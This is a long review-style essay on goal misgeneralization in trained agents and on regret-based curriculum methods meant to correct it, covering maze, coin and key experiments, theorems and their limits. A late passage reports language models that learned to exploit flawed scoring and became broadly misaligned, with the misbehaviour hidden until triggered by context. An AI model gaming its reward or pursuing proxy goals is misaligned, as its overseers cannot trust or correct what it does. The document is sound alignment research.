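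Making an agent more competent can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates their reward. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the reward estimates are biased, the agent also gets better at achieving the wrong goal.

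### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin placed at random. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

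Success rates on this test can mislead, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment, and their agent's average reward hardly changed when they made the coin invisible.

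Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that could cope with coins anywhere.

The original agent had already trained on 100,000 generated levels with varied layouts and obstacles, and more levels like these would probably not have helped. A generator protects against a proxy goal only if it produces distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy scores badly on the intended goal. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization can occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some proxy matches the intended goal in training but differs from it later. Open-ended training is designed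 to produce robust skills, but whether it also exposes the proxies depends on what the generator happens to vary.

Fixed tasks also have this weakness, and generated tasks could have it to a greater or lesser degree. A generator may vary features that no designer would have thought to vary, but nobody can read millions of levels to find the one feature that never changes. Some methods automatically search for levels with high regret, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these methods also correct proxy goals.

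### Gems, keys and trees

Training sometimes does not settle which goal is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This would be a failure if the designer wanted lines, but nothing in training had shown the agent that shape mattered more than colour.

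In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key it saw did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

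An agent's own actions can also change its environment in a way that reveals it has learned a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees on a ten-by-ten grid, with one point per tree, in a continuous run without episodes or resets. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping increased its reward, so the rewards didn't distinguish between chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably. Once it was good enough, it cleared the grid and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees alone when few remained.

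Shah and colleagues' tree experiment is the early experiment closest to training without an end, although its task never changed. Continued learning corrected the agent's mistake, but only because bare ground still had a tiny chance of growing a tree. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

### Two definitions and what they leave open

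Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by asking which of two explanations fits the agent's behaviour better. One explanation is that it is pursuing some goal. The other is that it is a "device", which follows a rule for reacting to what it observes. Let τ be a record of everything the agent did in an episode. The two explanations give τ the probabilities

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

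where R ranges over possible reward functions, d over possible devices, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues checked this with routes they constructed on a small grid. One set of routes always led to the place where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for a better explanation, was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation. Another set imitated a policy that had memorized a single path and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The device explanation fit these routes slightly better, at 69 compared with 72. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

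Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization so that it also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or a short period of extra training, gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not the intended one. The capability requirement excludes models that fail because they cannot do the intended task.

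Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward, and that Shah and colleagues specify no reference value either, though they do show a random policy's scores in two examples. Marklund and colleagues propose two reference points for judging how bad an outcome is. The *baseline value*, V∅, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, roughly a world without the benefits of human activity. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

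V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In the example grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

By this standard, an agent that runs past the coin is not harmful, because without an agent nobody would have collected the coin either. The agent that followed the bad guide was harmful, because it did worse than having no agent. None of these toy examples comes near a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense, since the agents had nothing valuable to destroy.

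### Goals that outlast their training

Most of these agents learned one task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another, which is closer to open-ended training. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

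Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different one of the 12 possible objects. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black object. They left out blue objects because they expected blue to behave like red. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The test objects included a new colour and two new shapes, which made 276 possible pairs, and each pair was tested for 100 episodes.

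These agents' choices between objects were mostly coherent, even though training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. That average covers 298 agents, including many whose mazes had also contained a worthless second object, and it excludes near-ties.

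Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more after the second stage, and valued the new feature much less than it would have without the earlier training. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the final preferences considerably, but Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had nothing in common.

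### Latent policy gradients

To explain these results, Brown and Young built a model of how preferences change during training, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, and works as follows:

1. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for the other eight features.
2. Ten hidden numbers, w, represent the agent's current preferences. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. The table S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
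3. In a maze with one object, the modelled agent reaches it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Simulated training adjusts w step by step to increase P + τh(P). Here h(P) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and a larger τ produces a less reliable agent.
5. With only the goal object present, every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and the movement stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
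6. The next stage of training starts from wherever w ended up.

A simplified case shows why old goals survive. Suppose that all features start at zero, are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, and that training stops when the goal's value, the sum of its features' values, reaches 1. Training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on red crosses adds only 0.25 each to red and cross. Red ends up at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5 because nothing has lowered it. The red diamond is now worth 1.25 and the red cross 1, so this agent would favour its old goal if it met both. If the goals had instead been a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, every feature would have ended at 0.5 whichever goal was trained first.

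Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to the choices of all 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that considered only the last stage did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The model also predicted the two-stage agents reasonably well when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents.

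These results come from one kind of network and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each agent. Shape influenced the agents' behaviour more than colour did, which Brown and Young attribute to the type of network they used. The model also treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

### If the curriculum never ends

Brown and Young never trained an agent on more than two goals, so any lesson for an endless curriculum is an inference. Traces of old goals could accumulate. Agents trained on a wider range of features did pursue more kinds of objects in the tests. After thousands of tasks, an agent might have a mixture of preferences that matches none of those tasks.

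An agent's pursuit of the wrong goal might not show up in its scores. In some of Brown and Young's runs, performance did not drop when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature that the agent already valued. A generator that rates levels by score would record a success even if the agent had succeeded because of an old preference.

Old preferences may also fade. In the model, training in a maze that contains a worthless object lowers the value of that object's features. A curriculum that brought back old goals as distractions would therefore weaken the agent's preferences for them, and a long and varied curriculum has more chances to do this. Whether preferences accumulate or fade probably depends on how often old goals reappear without a reward.

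Ordinary training in stages also leaves such traces, so this is again a difference of degree. But to predict these traces, a developer has to know what the agent trained on and roughly when. A developer who plans two stages already knows this. In POET, networks move between courses and replace one another, so the developer would need a complete record of each network's ancestry.

### Agents that know the task

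XLand seems to avoid much of this problem because it gives its agents a statement of the goal in every task. An agent cannot do well by always running to the same place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention earlier work by Starace (2023) on using descriptions in ordinary language to steer agents towards the right goal. However, an agent still has to learn what a goal statement means.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes distinguishing the form of a goal representation from its meaning. XLand's programmers fixed what each goal means for the reward, but training determines which situations the agent treats as satisfying it. If nearly all the purple objects an agent had seen were spheres, it could read "purple sphere" as "purple" and still do well. XLand mixes colours and shapes freely, which makes that mistake unlikely but doesn't prevent similar mistakes about features that never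 vary.

Habits that help with almost every goal could misgeneralize too. An agent might collect objects or follow other players when its current goal gives it no reason to, much as the agent in the key game kept collecting keys.

In XLand, the stated goal defines the reward, so the two always match. An agent that learned to make the statement true would therefore behave the same in every level as one that learned to do what the statement's writer wants. The difference would matter as soon as someone gave a mistaken instruction, but no level that XLand can generate would show which of the two an agent had learned.

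There is some evidence from a language model that stating the goal is not enough to prevent misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example contained exactly two unknowns, and Gopher had to ask the user for their values. The prompt also told it to give the answer once it knew the value of every variable. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. This failure can occur without a task generator, and a wide range of generated goals might well have prevented it.

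### Is there a goal inside the agent?

A sceptic could object that "goal" is only a label for behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition is open to this objection because it does not require the model to represent a goal or want anything. Several labels can also fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might be trying to go right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues tested these two labels by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, and the agent may not have had a single goal.

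In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and that corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so "go to the corner" would be a poor description of its goal. Three distances in the maze were enough to predict its choice 82.4% of the time. Being close to the cheese made the agent more likely to go for it.

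Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways.

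"Goal" is therefore more than a label here, because something inside this network represents where the cheese is and affects behaviour in a predictable way. The sceptic is still partly right, because the network has several tendencies that depend on its surroundings, rather than one stored goal. An agent that pursues the intended goal in one group of levels may not do so in another.

Later work has found other components of goal-directed behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a network playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, represents future box movements and that these plans influence its actions. The researchers hope to identify goals directly in the same way, so that developers can detect and correct misgeneralization. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026)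 warns that behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about where things are. The researchers therefore decoded a map of the surroundings from the activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to compare the model's actions with its apparent beliefs.

### Spreading effects in language models

Language models now go through several stages of training, and Brown and Young cite recent cases in which one stage affected behaviour far outside the subject it covered. Mia Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to exploit flawed scoring on harmless tasks also showed misaligned behaviour elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that further training on a narrow task can make a model broadly misaligned. Later in 2026, Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can merely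 hide this misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. The maze network's choices similarly depended on context.

Some of these cases are only partly goal misgeneralization. When a model earns reward by exploiting its scoring, the reward itself is faulty, and the resulting behaviour then spreads to situations the reward never covered. People chose the training tasks in these studies, so a narrow task can have wide effects even without an environment generator.

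## Whether adversarial task selection prevents wrong goals

A training program can search for levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, even if nobody knows which proxy goal the agent has learned. It does this by looking for levels where the agent does much worse than it could. For example, a mouse that runs to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese scores badly whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program should soon start placing the cheese away from the corner. If this works, letting a program choose the tasks could help correct wrong goals as well as cause them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the main case for this idea, with two theorems and experiments in three kinds of maze.

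### Regret

The simplest way to train on many levels is domain randomization. The program draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, lets the agent play them, and adjusts the agent to raise its average score. The distribution stays the same however the agent performs, so if one level in a thousand would expose a proxy goal, only about one in a thousand of the levels the agent plays will do so, no matter how long training lasts.

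Unsupervised environment design turns the choice of levels into a game between the agent, called the student, and a program called the teacher, which picks the levels that score highest on some measure of usefulness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomization is the special case in which every level counts as equally useful.

A teacher that picked the levels where the student scores lowest would favour impossible ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with their mazes. In most settings, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels the teacher kept, compared with 18% of ordinary random levels. The agents did not become competent in any kind of level.

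Michael Dennis and colleagues had already proposed a better measure in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), the paper that introduced the field. Their teacher maximizes regret. For a policy π in a level θ, regret is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all possible policies. An impossible level has zero regret, because no policy could do better, and so does a level that the agent has mastered. The teacher therefore gains only from levels that are possible but that the agent still gets wrong.

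In most environments nobody knows the best possible return, so Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses the difference between the two agents' scores instead. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the main theoretical result. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the student has a *minimax-regret* policy. This means no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

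Researchers developed these methods to make agents more skilful and speed up learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the methods also lead agents to pursue the intended goal.

### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training is imperfect and stops within a tolerance ε of the best possible result. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. In all other levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the intended goal perfectly. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and β of those in deployment.

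The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return, as in domain randomization, with returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy performs well enough that training could produce it, but it pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

The second theorem concerns training to minimize worst-case regret. Any policy within ε of the optimum on this objective also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment. This holds for every mixture of levels from the same space, including one with only distinguishing levels.

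For example, suppose 5 of 1,000 training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best. An agent that follows the proxy goal plays the other 995 levels perfectly. At worst it scores 0 instead of 1 in each of the five distinguishing levels, which lowers its average by only 0.005, so training stops. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same agent may fail all of them. Its training average would not have revealed this, since an agent with the right goal but slightly clumsy movements could have scored the same.

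Now suppose an adversary chooses the levels and picks only the five distinguishing ones. The agent's average regret is then 1, a hundred times the tolerance, so training has to continue and can stop only when no mixture of levels would give the agent an average regret above 0.01. Deployment is one of those mixtures, so the agent's average regret there is also at most 0.01. The rest of the proof shows that zero regret is achievable, which is true here because the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level.

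The first theorem shows only that a bad outcome is possible. An agent with the right goal would pass the same test, and which of the two agents training produces depends on what is easier for the network to learn. The result also depends on the tolerance. If training in the example continued until the average was within 0.004 of the best, an agent that scored 0 in all five distinguishing levels would no longer pass.

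The second theorem gives a strong guarantee about regret, but low regret does not ensure safety. Marklund and colleagues object to measuring performance against the optimum, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, because this does not distinguish merely imperfect results from harmful ones. If the best possible agent would improve people's situation by only 0.005, an agent within 0.01 of that optimum could leave them worse off than with no agent. In another setting, an agent with a regret of 0.5 could still be very useful.

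### The cheese mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in 13-by-13 mazes with random walls. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is always in the top left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. Reaching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no reward. Keys and Chests is a version of the earlier game in which agents collected more keys than they could use. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

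The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. The researchers compared domain randomization with two adversarial methods:

- **PLR** (prioritized level replay) keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments. Part of the time it draws new random levels, estimates the agent's regret in them without training on them, and keeps those with the highest regret. The rest of the time it trains the agent on levels from the store.
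- **ACCEL** does the same but also makes small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It keeps the altered levels if the agent's regret in them is high. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, though they could make variants of distinguishing levels already in the store.

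Each adversarial method used one of two measures of regret. One was exact, because a separate program calculated the best possible return in each maze. The other was an estimate of the kind available in practice, equal to the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze minus its current average return there.

With domain randomization, agents learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, they still played ordinary levels well but pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial method worked when the share was 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked well in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

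The researchers also found that distinguishing levels were more common among the levels the adversaries selected than in the underlying distribution, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. This is good evidence that the methods worked for the reason the theory gives, not just because they made the agents more skilful in general.

In Cheese on a Dish, extending domain randomization beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually corrected the agents when the share was 0.1%. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps helped less than most adversarial methods did within 200 million. However, the adversarial runs took about twice as long per training step, because the agent had to play extra levels for the program to rate.

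These thresholds depend partly on how the agent's input represents the environment. In Cheese on a Dish, the input represented the dish six times and the cheese only once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the input represented the dish only once, even domain randomization was fairly reliable at low shares. The adversarial methods' results changed much less, so these methods may be most useful when the proxy is easier to learn about than the goal.

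### When the adversary misses

The main negative result comes from Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate depends on the agent having done well in a level at least once, and with only three chests in a distinguishing level, the agent rarely got a high return by chance. ACCEL therefore underestimated how much better the agent could have done and stopped choosing the levels that would have corrected it. Editing levels made this worse by filling the store with variants of the wrong levels.

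The theory still gives a guarantee when the adversary is weak, but a weaker one. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is within η of the true maximum, the agent's possible loss in deployment rises from ε to ε + η. For example, if the adversary misses the maximum by 0.3, a guarantee of 0.01 becomes 0.31.

Common estimates of regret follow the agent's success rate more closely than its true regret, according to 2024 research described in *SPADE* (2026), a paper on generating training environments as executable programs. That research proposed scoring levels by *learnability* instead, which is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopts this score.

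Learnability may be a sensible guide to what an agent can learn next, but as a safeguard it could miss the agents whose goals are most consistently wrong. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal may never succeed in a distinguishing level, so p and learnability would both be 0, just as in an impossible level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

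In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) try to estimate regret more accurately. Their test environment is a maze with a locked door and a key. In most random levels the agent can reach the goal without using either, but in a few the door blocks the only route. These levels resemble distinguishing levels because they are rare and important, although the experiment tests the agent's skill rather than its goals.

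Mead and colleagues' measure, maximised negative advantage, uses the agent's own estimates of its future reward. It compares the outcome of a stretch of play with the agent's best prospects along the way, so a level scores highly if the agent seemed to be doing well and then did badly. PLR did extremely poorly in the locked-door mazes with two older regret estimates and much better with this one. They also built a generator, DEGen, that creates each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. This makes it easier to tell which of the generator's choices led to high regret. DEGen did best overall, and its lead grew when the training mazes expanded from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

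Maximised negative advantage might be good at exposing proxy goals. The CoinRun agent predicted reward near the wall at the end of the level, and a level would score highly if the agent's predictions fell sharply when no reward came. But Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels. An agent that never goes for the coin would therefore escape detection. An antagonist like the one in PAIRED could help if it learned the intended goal, but two agents with the same training might well learn the same proxy.

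### When the reward is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases. This assumption matters more for adversarial training than for domain randomization, because the adversary seeks out unusual levels.

Suppose a flaw in the simulator lets an agent earn a return of 1 in a level where the best possible return without the flaw is 0.5. An agent that plays as well as possible without using the flaw then has a regret of 0.5. An adversary that measures regret accurately will keep presenting this level until the agent learns to exploit the flaw, which it might rarely encounter under domain randomization. Adversarial selection can therefore teach a wrong goal when the reward is faulty, even though it can correct one when the reward is right. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found such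 flaws even though no program was searching for levels that contained them. The risk is probably greater when another model estimates the reward, as in the SIMA 2 training cycle, because that model's errors are harder to list in advance.

### When no level exposes the proxy

The guarantee also covers only levels that the generator can produce. If the cheese is in the corner in every such level, an agent that goes to the corner has zero regret, and even a perfect adversary cannot find a level where the agent fails.

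Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens when the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels. PLR and the main version of ACCEL failed to prevent goal misgeneralization, as expected, but a version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, did prevent it. This shows that a good editing method can make up for a poor initial distribution. But the researchers designed those edits knowing which features mattered. A developer who doesn't know the proxy would need a range of edits wide enough to change the relevant feature by chance.

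Even when distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, the adversarial methods still selected more of them, and in some cases the agents then found cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did poorly regardless of the region's size. When no available level distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a different approach, in which the agent recognizes an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

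### A level space that keeps growing

Everything so far applies to a finite space of levels that stays the same throughout training, so a developer with a fixed maze generator can use PLR or ACCEL just as well. The safety benefit comes from adapting the choice of levels to the agent and does not depend on training being open-ended.

The guarantee is temporary if the space of levels grows. Suppose training has reduced the agent's worst-case regret to 0.01, and the generator then gains a new kind of object. The theorem still covers the old levels but not levels that contain the new object, where the agent's regret could be anything up to 1.

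The loss of protection depends on how much of deployment is new. Suppose a share q of the situations in deployment lies outside the space that the agent's training covered. The agent loses at most ε on average in familiar situations and at most 1 in new ones, so its average loss is at most

(1 − q)ε + q.

If ε is 0.01 and 5% of situations are new, this comes to 0.0595, which may be tolerable. If half are new, it comes to 0.505, and the guarantee is of little use.

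A developer can restore the guarantee by training until worst-case regret is low again across the enlarged space, including the old levels. But if the generator adds levels faster than training can lower the regret, the agent never reaches the state the theorem describes. The search also gets harder as the space grows. Mead and colleagues found that methods relying on random sampling became less effective after a modest increase in the size of a maze. An open-ended generator would add new kinds of level as well as larger ones, and the fixed store of 4,096 levels would cover a shrinking part of the space.

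Growth also has an advantage. A fixed generator that never moves the cheese will never expose the corner-seeking mouse, while a growing one might eventually start to move it. So a fixed space can have a permanent blind spot and a lasting guarantee about everything else, and growth may remove both. This looks like a difference in kind, because a developer with a fixed space can in principle cover all of it. Hughes and colleagues expect POET's search to level off once it has exhausted its environment's parameters. If they are right, the limit that makes a lasting guarantee possible also stops the search from producing new things.

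The theorem concerns only the policy at the end of successful training. If training stops earlier, the agent may keep preferences from goals it learned along the way, as Brown and Young's agents did. With an adaptive teacher, nobody sets the order of those goals in advance. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the agent's behaviour continually affects which levels come next, and how those levels in turn change its behaviour.

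Newer methods generate tasks as well as levels. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), for example, extends unsupervised environment design to choose tasks and levels together. This could expose agents that misread their instructions, if the reward for each task is correct. In a complete AI-generating algorithm, however, the generator would also write the reward function. Regret would then measure how far the agent falls short under that reward function, and an agent with zero regret could still be pursuing a goal its designers did not want.

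### Why training can stall

The proof of the second theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about a level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows what can go wrong when it cannot, using a mix of ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent cannot tell which. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which gives an average return of 0. A policy that happened to choose correctly would get 1, so the agent's regret is 1 and cannot be reduced. In an ordinary maze, the reward is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so regret never exceeds 0.9.

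An adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing the T-mazes forever, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them. The agent therefore never gets the practice it needs in ordinary mazes. Even if its policy performs very poorly on everything else, it still counts as minimax-regret, because no policy could reduce the worst-case regret below 1.

Stalling also undermines the protection against wrong goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents with a limited view, but the permitted loss then grows by the unavoidable regret in the worst levels minus that in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that the agent could in principle solve perfectly, this difference is 1. The theorem then permits a loss of 1 + ε in mazes where the maximum reward is 0.9, so it offers no protection. An agent could ignore the goal in every ordinary maze, and the adversary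 would never have an incentive to correct it.

Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, responds by training in rounds:

1. An adversary plays the levels with the highest regret until the agent stops improving. In practice, ReMiDi simply runs this round for a fixed number of steps.
2. The program then preserves the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in those levels.
3. A new adversary chooses among the remaining levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. The agent learns only from the parts of an episode that could not have happened before.
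4. The process repeats, ideally until the adversaries have covered every level.

If each round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and its worst regret in the remaining levels falls or stays the same.

In one test, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed it which lever was correct, and others hid the answer but had rewards ten times larger. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, where it could only guess, and the agent then failed even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent guessed as well as PLR's and chose perfectly when it could see the answer. In another test, simulated robots had to walk, but the adversary could also choose an unrelated guessing task. A four-legged robot scored −50 after training with PLR and 257 with ReMiDi.

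Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stalling, and say that stalling had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that imperfect estimates of regret partly hide it. This is a problem for the safety case, because the more accurate estimates that would have helped in Keys and Chests could also make stalling more common. They expect stalling to matter more in complex environments, where agents usually see only part of the environment's state. ReMiDi also has to know whether a situation could have arisen in an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. They tested the algorithm on skill, and whether it also prevents goal misgeneralization remains to be shown.

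### Skill without the right goal

The largest recent comparison of these methods also concerns skill. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, in 350 runs. No method was among the best for every robot and every kind of terrain. Domain randomization over the full range of terrain was never among the best, but this is not strong evidence for the adversarial methods, because randomization restricted to easy terrain often did very well. On the robot Go1, it solved 61.6% of moderately difficult random levels, compared with 53.7% for ACCEL, 34.9% for full randomization and 28.9% for PAIRED. ACCEL did better than easy-terrain randomization on unfamiliar kinds of terrain, at 45.1% compared with 38.6%.

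Some of the benefit attributed to regret may therefore come from starting with easy levels. That explanation fits the maze results less well, since the adversaries there visibly selected more distinguishing levels. Still, a better score on a skill benchmark is no evidence that a curriculum has corrected the agent's goal, because easy levels can teach a skill such as walking without revealing which goal the agent is pursuing.

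Abdel Sadek and colleagues, citing an argument from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warn that a technique could make outcomes worse if it makes agents capable in more situations but doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization. Unsupervised environment design could become such a technique if developers adopted it to make agents more skilled and relied on poor estimates of regret.

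They are still hopeful about more advanced systems, because as AI becomes more capable, the adversaries should become better at finding or constructing the rare levels that expose a proxy goal. This is plausible for mazes, where a program can calculate the best possible return. But when people cannot score a task reliably, a more capable adversary would also be better at finding the levels where the reward is wrong.

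## Finding capabilities that nobody planned

An adversary that chooses levels by regret looks for tasks that an agent does badly. Developers also need to know what an agent does well, including things they never meant it to learn. Once training has stopped and they have one finished agent, they can test it, search for situations that bring out unusual behaviour, train it a little further, or examine its network. All of these methods have turned up surprises, but any of them can miss an ability the agent has.

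### What counts as a capability

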